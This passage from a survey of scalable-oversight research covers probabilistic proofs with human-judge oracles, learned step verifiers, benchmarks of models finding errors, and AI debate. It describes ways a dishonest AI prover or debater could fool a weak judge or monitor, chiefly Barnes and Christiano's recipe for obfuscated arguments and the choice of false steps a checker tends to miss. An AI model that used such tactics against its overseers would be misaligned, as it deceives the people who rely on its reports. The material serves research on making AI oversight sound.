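Computers already store prose as bits, so a prover could easily encode an essay in the Hadamard code. The third test is harder to apply to prose, because its equations have to express what makes a step valid. For a proof in a formal language, those equations come from the language's rules. A step in a prose argument is valid if a competent reader would accept it, and nobody has equations for that.

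The prover could instead encode the reader's verdicts, with 1 for each step the reader would accept. If one of the 200 steps is false, the true verdicts are 199 ones and a zero, but a dishonest prover encodes 200 ones. The resulting table passes the linearity test because it is a valid encoding, though it differs from the encoding of the true verdicts in half its entries. To detect a difference, the verifier has to compute an entry of the true encoding, which requires asking the reader about every step in a random subset of about 100. This gives an even chance of catching the error, the same as if the judge read 100 random steps without the encoding.

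The more compact codes use polynomials, so, like the leaflet protocol, they need the reader's opinion at points that don't correspond to any real question.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a more practical kind of rewriting, in which a model turns a prose proof into modules and checks each one separately. This may make errors easier to recognize, but it does not spread them across the proof. A single false step may affect only one module, so the model still has to check every module.

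### Oracles that defeat every spot-check

Fortnow's proof that the PCP theorem fails for some oracles shows that no code, however clever, works with every judge. Any approved text certifies the claim that a judge would approve at least one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible 200-bit texts. A verifier that reads all 200 bits can confirm this certificate with one question to the judge.

Suppose a verifier reads only 10 bits of an encoded proof and can ask the judge 10,000 questions. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so for any one sequence of coin tosses, the verifier could ask at most about 10 million different questions, whatever proof it receives. As in the leaflet problem, there must be a text that it almost never asks about, so it cannot reliably tell a judge who approves only that text from one who approves nothing.

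Fortnow constructed an oracle specially to make PCPs fail. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, showed that more natural oracles have the same effect. They considered problems where checking a certificate takes t steps, including questions to the oracle. A verifier can always read the whole certificate and check it. Chiesa and Liu asked whether some PCP would let it read far fewer than t places, with the number becoming a vanishing fraction of t as t grows. They allowed the verifier any polynomial amount of time, and as many questions to the oracle as it could ask in that time. They proved that no PCP can do this for all such problems with any of three oracles:

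- a random function, the kind of oracle that Chang and colleagues used;
- a random generic group, which lets the verifier combine the elements of a mathematical group but gives them random labels;
- a random low-degree polynomial over a finite field.

With a random function as an oracle, PCPs also cannot substantially shorten the checking of a computation that has no certificate. Without an oracle, they give exponential savings whether or not there is a certificate. The negative results extend to interactive proofs, so asking a single prover more questions would not help either.

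The result for polynomials is the most surprising, because most PCPs use low-degree polynomials for their codes. The verifier here can ask for the oracle's value at x = 37, but it must still read most of the certificate. This is consistent with Fortnow's proof that IP = PSPACE holds for certain algebraic oracles, because his verifier may read messages of any polynomial length, while Chiesa and Liu asked whether the verifier could read less than the full certificate. The polynomial result does show that algebraic structure in a judge is not always enough to make spot-checks possible. Chen, Kalai and Xi's other condition, that a few wrong oracle answers cannot change the outcome, does not depend on such structure.

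Chiesa and Liu were interested in cryptography, where researchers often need PCPs for computations that use a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse. The computation needed to produce such a proof typically depends on the size of the circuit that computes the function, so cryptographers design special hash functions with small circuits. The impossibility results are strong evidence that such designs are necessary. This approach doesn't work for a human judge, because there is no circuit to shrink.

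A language model's verdict on a step is computed by known arithmetic, so it can be expressed as a circuit. In principle, a prover could supply an encoded proof that a particular model accepted all 200 steps. The proof would have to cover billions of arithmetic operations for each word the model read. It would show only that the model accepted the steps, so it would still be valid if the model was wrong about step 143.

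The theorems do not settle the matter for human judges. Chiesa and Liu prove that random functions can be replaced by any oracle whose answers are close enough to uniformly random, but human opinions are much more regular. They also suggest that if a verifier could learn an oracle's behavior from a few queries, it could replace the oracle with a program, and the usual methods for building PCPs might then work. They expect PCPs to fail when the oracle is hard to learn, but leave finding an exact criterion as an open problem. Language models can predict many human judgments, so it matters how well a machine can learn to make them.

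### Learning to check every step

If a machine learned to judge steps as a person does, it could read all 200. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many examples it would need. The paper's verifier receives a problem and the steps so far, and judges whether the last step is a legitimate inference from what came before. It checks an argument's steps in order and reports the first one it rejects.

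The theory assumes that the learner starts with a list of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. It also assumes, as *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) states, that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps alone. The second assumption is plausible for algebra but doubtful for much prose. A reader who checked the ambiguous iceberg argument one step at a time could have accepted every step.

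In the simplest version of the 2025 theory, the learner sees arguments with the first false step labeled and picks any candidate that fits them all. It needs about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidates. With about a million candidates (2²⁰), it needs about 1,850 examples for an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

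This guarantee covers only new arguments from the same source as the examples. If a model learns that the verifier rejected step 12, it may rewrite the step and try again until something passes, and the guarantee does not cover the result. A debater in training does much the same thing, because training rewards arguments that the judge accepts.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no false argument at all. If each problem has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees all of them, about 1,850 problems are again enough. But there are countless correct ways to write most prose arguments. If the learner sees only one random correct argument per problem and must produce a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct ones, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With a million candidates,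 the worst case takes more than 260,000 examples.

In the worst case, each candidate forbids a different block of arguments, and the learner can infer from a correct argument only that one block is allowed. Learning is much easier if the candidates differ only in which of 20 axioms they accept. There are again about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

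The 2026 paper drops the assumption that arguments come from a fixed source. They can arrive in any order, even from a model that adapts to the verifier, and an expert reveals the first false step after each verdict. If both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are allowed, a learner with N candidates can limit its total mistakes to about log₂ N, or about 20 for a million candidates. If it may never accept a false step, it can be forced into N − 1 wrong rejections. Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers the paper's bound for a million candidates from about a million mistakes to 1,447.

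The expert has to judge arguments that the model produced in response to the verifier. A verifier that learns only from recorded exchanges between the model and the expert may accept false steps much more often, because one early mistake can lead the model to arguments that rarely appear in the recordings.

A good verifier can also make a weak model far more reliable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 200 steps without an error less than once in a billion runs. If a perfect verifier rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to five independent attempts at each one, the model completes all 200 steps about 99.8% of the time. Like the rest of the theory, this depends on an expert whose verdicts are right.

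### How well models find the false step

Several papers from 2026 measured how well language models can locate an error in written reasoning. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model reads a proof and either gives the number of the first wrong step or calls the proof correct. The model's exact accuracy is the proportion of proofs where this answer matches the label. In *LeanPRM* (2026), models instead labeled every step. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got all the labels right for 72% to 80% of proofs. These figures include correct proofs, so they are not directly comparable to the 5% from reading 10 random steps, but models clearly do much better than chance.

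GPT-6 Astra may do better still. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used it to locate errors in failed attempts at problems, and a second model confirmed about 90% of the locations in a sample of 48. This audit relied on the second model's judgment and did not measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

Finding errors is harder in long records of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six somewhat older models on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. On short scientific tasks, the models located the failure exactly up to 63% of the time. On long software tasks, no model did so more than 27% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was off by about seven steps on average.

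Bob could lose the debate by naming a step a few away from the error, because the judge checks only the step he names. If Alice makes an error at step 40 and reasons correctly from it afterwards, step 47 passes the check even though its conclusion is false. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how this can mislead step-by-step checkers. A faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear later, so the first step a checker rejects may not be the one that introduced the error.

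The errors that models miss can also be the ones a dishonest debater would choose. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) collected 21 difficult proofs, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught the errors in eight of these. The two it missed looked rigorous but presented false mathematics on topics the model did not know well. An agent that checked every step strictly was meant to catch such cases, but it failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. In a debate, Alice would be training against Bob, so she would have a reason to look for the kind of false step he tends to miss.

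## The view that one prover is enough when errors are diluted or the judge has structure

If Alice learns which false steps Bob tends to miss, debate doesn't protect the judge from those steps. The debate theorems rule this out by assuming that the correct side plays well, but real models may not.

Chen and colleagues argued in July 2026 for doing without Bob because of this worry. A proof with one prover does not depend on a truthful, evenly matched opponent, because its soundness covers every strategy a lying prover could follow. But some tasks that involve a human judge cannot have such proofs, so the argument is about which tasks allow them.

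### When every answer matters

Chang and colleagues had already shown that one prover is not enough with a random oracle, but their lying prover had unlimited computing power. Language models have limited computing power, and cryptographers often exploit such limits. They call a protocol an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with feasible computing power. A succinct argument also lets the verifier do far less work than the computation being checked requires. Without an oracle, succinct arguments exist for every problem in NP.

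Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no argument works for all t-step computations that query a random oracle if the number of queries the verifier makes to the oracle is a vanishing fraction of t. This holds even if the prover and verifier interact over many rounds and the verifier may be wrong a third of the time.

A smaller version of the leaflet problem shows why. Suppose a computation reports whether the number of clear leaflets among 1,000 is odd, and the verifier asks the judge about only 100 of them. A lying prover picks one leaflet at random, uses the opposite of the judge's opinion of it in the computation, and does everything else honestly. At least nine times in ten, the verifier never asks about that leaflet and sees nothing wrong. Lying takes no more computing power than telling the truth, so limiting the prover's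 power does not help.

The conclusion is hard to verify because it depends on all 1,000 answers. Chen and colleagues therefore study conclusions that a few wrong answers cannot change, and judges whose answers are so closely related that the verifier can use one answer to test all the others.

### Diluted errors

A computation is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover defending a false conclusion must then give false answers to more than that fraction of the questions. If ε is 5%, a randomly chosen answer has more than a 5% chance of being false. The probability that 60 randomly chosen answers are all true is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 checks find a false answer at least 95% of the time, however many answers there are. If only one of 200 answers were false, 60 checks would find it only 30% of the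 time.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for tasks that rely on human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse is not very meaningful. They also suggest creating robustness through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind protects against careless answers, but it does not dilute a real flaw. Chen and colleagues' opening example is a contract, where every passage has to be right. If one of 5,000 passages is bad, the prover has to lie about one answer in 5,000. If three people judge each passage, the prover can lie about all three verdicts on the bad one, which is three answers in 15,000, or about just two of them and still win the majority. The verifier would need thousands of random checks in either case. Chen and colleagues leave open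 how to turn their intuition about redundancy into a theoretical model.

### Making the spot-checks count

Besides checking answers at random, the verifier has to confirm, without reading the whole list, that the computation generates the listed questions and that the listed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The simplest protocol is for computations where no question depends on an earlier answer.

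1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer. It then gives an interactive proof of proximity that these answers lead to the claimed conclusion. This kind of proof lets a verifier check a long text by reading a few places. It exposes texts that are far from every acceptable one, but may miss those that are only slightly wrong. At the end, the verifier names the places it wants to read, and their number grows in proportion to 1/ε.
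2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the judge.
3. The prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the computation asks these questions. Working out the questions does not involve the judge, so the algebraic method applies.

If the claim is false, the true answers lead to a different conclusion. Because the computation is robust, so does every list of answers that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of its places. The true list is therefore far from any list that would support the claim, and checking the proof of proximity reveals that the claim is false. The prover could avoid detection only by sending entries that are not on the true list, which steps 2 and 3 prevent. The algebra applies only to the program that connects the judgments, and the judge answers only real questions.

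In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine review, further questions about a study arise only if the judge finds no clear flaw in it. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers at lower levels, and run a proof of proximity for each level, starting from the top. This leaves a loophole, because the proof for level 2 shows only that the questions there follow from some list close to the true list for level 1. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which places the verifier wants to read.

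To close the loophole, the prover begins by sending a checksum of each level's list. The check digit on a bank card works similarly, because two card numbers that differ in a single digit never have the same check digit. The checksums are long enough that no two different lists close to the true one share a checksum, so at most one such list matches what the prover sent. The recursion ends at the lowest level, where the questions depend only on the input and an ordinary interactive proof is enough.

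If the prover has only feasible computing power, cryptography simplifies this. The prover compresses the list into a short code with a hash function, and can later reveal any entry with evidence that it matches the code. Changing an entry afterwards would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for a good hash function. The prover then uses a succinct argument, devised by Kilian in 1992, to show that the committed answers lead to the conclusion. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the judge. For ε = 5%, that is 40 questions, and the probability of missing a lie is about 13%. With 60 questions, it falls below 5%.

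The table gives the resource bounds that Chen and colleagues prove, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of answers the computation needs from the judge, d is the number of levels, and D is the depth of the computation, meaning the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence.

| Setting | Provers covered | Questions to the judge | Rounds | Verifier's running time |
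|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level of questions | All | 1/ε | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, d levels | All | d/ε | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, list committed with a hash | Those with feasible computing power | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Those with feasible computing power | 1 | log n | n |

Without cryptography, the verifier's program has to do a lot of computation. If a computation needs a million answers and ε is 5%, the program's running time includes a term of 50,000 times the depth. A computation that tolerates errors in 5% of the answers also tolerates errors in 0.1%, so the verifier can set ε to 0.1% instead. This reduces the term to 1,000 times the depth, but the verifier has to ask the judge 50 times as many questions.

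An honest prover that predicts the judge imperfectly is also less likely to fail under random checks. In the debate about the contract, Alice could lose because of one wrong prediction. A single prover whose predictions are 99.9% accurate passes 60 random checks about 94% of the time, and its few errors don't affect a robust conclusion. But at 99% accuracy, it passes only about 55% of the time, unless the verifier allows an occasional error.

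### One question at a random point

The last row of the table requires an oracle whose answers come from a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, but it does not require robustness.

A toy judge answers question z with z² modulo 101. A computation relies on questions 4, 7 and 10, whose true answers are 16, 49 and 100. The prover tries to claim that the answer to question 7 is 50.

1. The prover encodes the questions as a polynomial, here G(t) = 3t + 1, which gives 4, 7 and 10 for t = 1, 2 and 3. It encodes the answers as another polynomial, F, and commits to both. An honest prover would use F(t) = (3t + 1)². The lying prover uses the only curve of degree at most 2 that passes through 16, 50 and 100.
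2. The prover gives a succinct argument that the computation, with these questions and answers, reaches the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 20. The prover must reveal G(20), which is 61, and F(20), which on the false curve is 65.
4. The verifier asks the judge question 61. The answer is 61² modulo 101, or 85, so the verifier rejects.

The true and false curves meet in at most two points, so at least 99 of the 101 possible choices expose the lie. A realistic protocol uses a much larger field, such as one with 2¹²⁸ elements. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 50, two different polynomials could agree at no more than about 50 million points, so the verifier would almost never pick one of them.

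Chiesa and Liu's negative result for random low-degree polynomials does not contradict this, because their theorem concerns provers with unlimited computing power, which could break the commitments that the one-question protocol relies on. Barbara and colleagues likewise contrast their own impossibility result with earlier succinct arguments for low-degree and other structured oracles.

Question 61 is a problem for a human judge. The verifier chose it by picking a random point of the field, and it was not one of the questions used in the computation. The toy judge can answer for any number, but for a person a random point, such as x = 37 and y = 5 for the leaflet, almost never corresponds to a real question. Chen and colleagues state that the parties must be able to query the oracle at every point of the field.

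A standard construction turns any database into a low-degree oracle. But applying it to a person's opinions would, as with the leaflets, first require an answer to every possible question, and nobody has shown that there is an easier way. Chen and colleagues call the result a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might describe human judgment better.

### Claims that need no judge

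When the claim is exact, there is no oracle to work around, so the classical theorems apply directly. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum use them in their work on self-proving models. Such a model gives an answer and then uses an interactive proof to prove it to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Soundness holds against every prover, so users do not have to trust the model. Completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so the model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

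Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give Freivalds' test as a simple example of an exact check. A model claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The verifier picks a random vector t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so ten tests miss an error less than once in a thousand. For 20-by-20 matrices, five tests take 11,700 additions and multiplications, while computing the product takes 15,600, and the gap grows with the size of the matrices.

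Mathematical proofs can have an exact verifier too. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It reads the whole proof, as an NP verifier reads a certificate, and needs neither an opponent nor random checks. When a proof has no formal version, people have to check it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (September 2026) includes lower-bound proofs that Claude Fable 5.1 helped write and that the paper's human authors verified and refined.

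Even if Lean checked the proof, a person would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a claim concerns all prime numbers greater than 2, and whoever formalises it types "less than" by mistake. There are no primes less than 2, so the mistaken statement is true whatever property it claims they have, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Checking the formal statement of a well-known conjecture may mean reading a few lines and the definitions behind them, but for a claim such as "this contract protects the client", writing the formal statement would take most of the effort.

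### Training one model to be checkable

Researchers have also tried to train a single prover to write solutions that a weak verifier can check. In these prover-verifier games, the prover sometimes has to argue for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one, while the verifier, a smaller model, learns to tell the two apart. This opposition exists only during training, and in use one model presents one solution.

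Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, cite a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained to be checkable as well as correct got 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee therefore train a solver only to find answers, and a separate translator to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the answer. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method.

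Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium of their game has a translator that keeps the solver's answers and a verifier that accepts no wrong solution. Their experiment used small, old models and ran for only two rounds. The deceptive translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had improved, but this evidence falls far short of showing soundness against every prover. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

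### When the verifier is a person

In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the verifier is a program and the human's answers define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead make the human the verifier and allow for mistakes. They ask when a person questioning a language model can count as carrying out an interactive proof, and find that each check needs three numbers:

- an upper limit q on the chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly;
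- a lower limit c on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly;
- a lower limit a on the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

The first two limits must hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation and however a dishonest model words its replies. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person keeps a running score and divides it by this bound after each pass. They reject the claim at the first failure. If they accept only when the score reaches 20, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 5%, whatever the model's strategy. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a and c over all the rounds needed, so each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail.

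Zhang and colleagues apply this to a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The model claims that the schedule meets all of them. The organiser checks requirements at random and gets each check right 90% of the time. If one requirement fails, each check has only a 0.9% chance of finding it, so the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes either series is close to zero. Checking each requirement once would be much better.

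Like the contract, the schedule is hard to spot-check because one bad entry makes the whole claim false. If errors were diluted, so that a false schedule had to break at least five requirements, 66 passed checks would be enough. But dilution doesn't make the organiser more reliable, and one who gets one check in ten wrong could still reject nearly every correct schedule before reaching 66.

In the paper's experiments, models played both prover and verifier. The verifier had no prescribed checks or running score, so the experiments do not test the theorems. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, as verifier, accepted 6% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. It accepted 9% when Sonnet also knew that it faced a smaller model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial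 answers and 25% of its correct ones. Questioning a single prover did not help there, perhaps because Haiku knew too little to ask about the right things.

### The reply from the debate side

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) responds to Chen and colleagues. Brown-Cohen, one of the designers of doubly-efficient debate, is a co-author. The paper's main objection is that the single-prover protocol needs an explicit circuit, fixed at the start, that describes the whole computation. The researcher's plan in the caffeine review comes close to such a circuit, but the debate about Alaska and Bali has nothing similar. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice breaks a claim into parts as the debate proceeds, and the parties agree in advance only on a simple rule for combining the answers.

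Chen and colleagues concede the point in their conclusion. Their verifier is too weak to carry out the computation but needs a description of it, and they leave open what to do about tasks that people do not know how to perform. The objection also applies to the 2023 debate protocols, which check the steps of a program that all parties know.

Li and colleagues also argue that ε-robustness is a special case of their own condition, a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors in the parts overturn a conclusion. Robustness counts errors in all parts equally. Suppose a conclusion requires that one safety trial be sound and that a majority of 99 smaller studies support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. One false answer about the trial could reverse the conclusion, so the argument is not robust even to 1% of errors. But if Bob examines the trial a fifth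 of the time and otherwise a random study that Alice says supports the conclusion, he has roughly a one in five chance of catching a lie about the conclusion. A lone verifier could weight its checks the same way if it knew in advance which parts mattered most. In the debate, Bob works this out each time Alice breaks up a claim.

The two approaches are more similar than their papers' titles suggest. Bob no longer has to know where the error is, which was his main contribution to earlier debates. He picks a part at random, with suitable probabilities, much as Chen and colleagues' verifier does. Both need arguments in which a false conclusion requires many errors, or errors in a few places that someone can identify beforehand. Neither can efficiently check a contract that one bad passage in an unknown place would ruin.

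## The view that the debaters' own limits decide the matter

If a contract has one bad passage in 5,000, debate guards against a dishonest Alice as long as Bob can find that passage. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes he can, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano argued that real debaters will often fail at this, because a dishonest one can build an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw neither side can find. They had noticed the problem while watching people debate physics, and they had no remedy for it.

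### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began testing debate with people in place of AI systems. The debaters knew physics well, but the judges did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team avoided a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain the behavior seen in videos.

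The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters. The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and many of them rushed. But the debates were also unreliable with clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. The team decided that the rules were the problem and began testing new ones, mostly on themselves.

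Dishonest debaters often won by being evasive. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other side pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The new rules therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided only the last round.

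The team went on to fix several other problems:

- A debater could use an ambiguous phrase and choose its meaning later. Cross-examination dealt with this, as in the iceberg debate.
- A debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things, leaving no false claim to attack. Each round now also asks which answer the claims support, so the honest debater can make the framing the subject of the next round.
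- A debater could stall by returning to the same point again and again. Choosing the next subject now costs a small part of the debater's score. The honest side wins this back when it reaches a real mistake.
- A debater could gain by sounding too sure. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest side says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer will favour the dishonest side 98% of the time. The team switched to a logarithmic score, which on average costs the overconfident debater about 0.18 points and the honest one about 0.10.

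The remaining problem arose when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressures at the two pipes differed, so one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

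### A factor nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have factored it, and it is more than twice as long as any number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored.

A laptop can show in a fraction of a second that RSA-2048 is not prime. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. For a 2,048-bit number, the test takes about 2,000 squarings.

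Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime anyway. She divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into 1,024 intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of them does. All but one of these claims are true. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one is false, but not which. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right interval for the next round. If he does, Alice divides that interval into 1,024 smaller ones and he has to guess again. The chance of two correct guesses is about one in a million, and he would need nearly 100 in a row to reach a range of a trillion numbers, which a computer could search.

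In the debate about counting primes, Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. In this debate, no efficient strategy can reliably win for him if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. If he had a quick way to choose the right interval every time, he could factor the number quickly by dividing the range himself and applying his method about 100 times.

The theorem about PSPACE is still true. If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can factor the number before the debate starts and attack the right interval in every round. The theorem guarantees that this winning strategy exists, but doesn't limit how much computation it requires.

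The method also works for sums. Suppose both debaters know how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, but can count exactly only within blocks of about a million numbers and have to estimate for larger ranges. Alice overstates the total by 16. She estimates the count for each half of the range, then adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to her false total. Each half is about 8 too high on average, which is too small an error for Bob to detect with his estimates, so he picks a half at random. The error shrinks with each halving, and after 20 halvings they reach a single block, whose primes Bob can count. If Alice's estimates are good, only about 16 of the million blocks contain an error, so Bob catches her about once in 65,000 debates.

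### What debaters with limited power can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the verifier may make random choices when checking the certificate. In practice, a debater must be able to write out the whole argument. They point out that there is then little need for an elaborate debate, because both sides could write out their arguments and a model trained to imitate human judges could check every line.

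Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit. Alice writes a complete record of an agreed computation, so she cannot choose how to divide up the question. If that computation is the primality test, she has to write out its 2,000 squarings, and Bob finds a false one by doing them himself. Obfuscated arguments become possible when the full argument is too long to write and Alice chooses how to break it up. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists the effect of limiting that power as an open problem.

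How much this matters depends on how often a strong model knows something without being able to give a short argument for it. Barnes and Christiano think human experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

In an April 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a debater who knows from experience that a physics problem is easier to solve by considering energy than by considering forces. A model could have learned such a rule because it worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model would have to claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data, then divide whichever half its opponent disputed. Neither debater remembers the individual examples, so neither knows where a false claim would be.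 Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

### Can a judge recognize an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring argument itself to fool anyone. Bob can present the primality test with a proof that it works. Alice may reply that the proof contains an error she can't locate, just as Bob says of her intervals, but finding an error in a short proof would be much easier than factoring a 2,048-bit number. So the judge can count Alice's failure to find an error as evidence for the proof, even though Bob's failure to find the factor is no evidence for Alice.

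They feared that judges would have no such clue in other subjects, because there is a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is false. Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice then supports each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten levels, her argument rests on 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. In a physics debate, she would choose statements that an honest debater might plausibly use.

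Bob can honestly say only that each of these claims has a 0.1% chance of being false. His opponent tells the judge that the long argument is sound, and Bob says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear the same thing if the argument were sound and Bob were lying. Checking any one claim would rarely show who is right, because the claim would almost certainly be true even if the argument were flawed.

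Honest arguments about physics were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two such arguments as trees of claims. One tree had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. At the ends of its branches, the two sides' confidence in a claim never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

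This is weaker evidence than the factoring example, which shows conclusively that obfuscated arguments exist if factoring is hard. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can construct such arguments for physics questions. The team had written several and judged informally that the method would work with practice. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

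### Questions that only a machine can answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem mathematically by adding a second oracle. The first still represents human judgment. The second represents the intuition the debaters acquired in training, and both debaters can consult it. It can answer every question a human can, and some that a human can't. Either oracle may reply "I don't know".

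Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that every answer from machine intuition has a longer justification in steps that humans can judge. They base this on the extended Church-Turing thesis, an unproven conjecture that a simple standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis holds, it applies to both human judgment and a language model's reasoning, since both are computations. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the human version far too long to write.

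Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 steps, each of which relies on its intuition, and justifying each step to a human takes another 1,000. The complete human version has a million steps. A recursive debate is much shorter:

1. Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, and Bob points to one he says is wrong.
2. Alice writes the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind it, and Bob again points to one.
3. The human checks that step.

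Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four such levels, 4,000 steps would replace a trillion.

This works if machine intuition can answer every question Alice relies on, because Bob can ask the same questions and see where her answers differ. He can't make that comparison when the reply is "I don't know". Suppose that is the reply to all 1,000 questions. Alice can make up the answers, and in the worst case 999 are right and the wrong one produces a false conclusion. To be sure of finding the error, Bob must expand all 1,000 answers, which takes a million steps, so the recursion saves no work.

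In the factoring debate, both models can tell that the number has a factor, but they have no intuition about whether a particular interval contains one. Adding more levels doesn't help, because Alice can make up answers at each level.

### Planting a question with a known answer

Bob knows that he and Alice have the same intuition, so if he can't tell which interval contains the factor, neither can she. Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a way for him to prove this to the judge.

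In their proposal, Bob chooses two large primes and multiplies them. He gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, and asks which intervals contain a factor. If she pretends to know and gets it wrong, Bob exposes her by revealing the primes.

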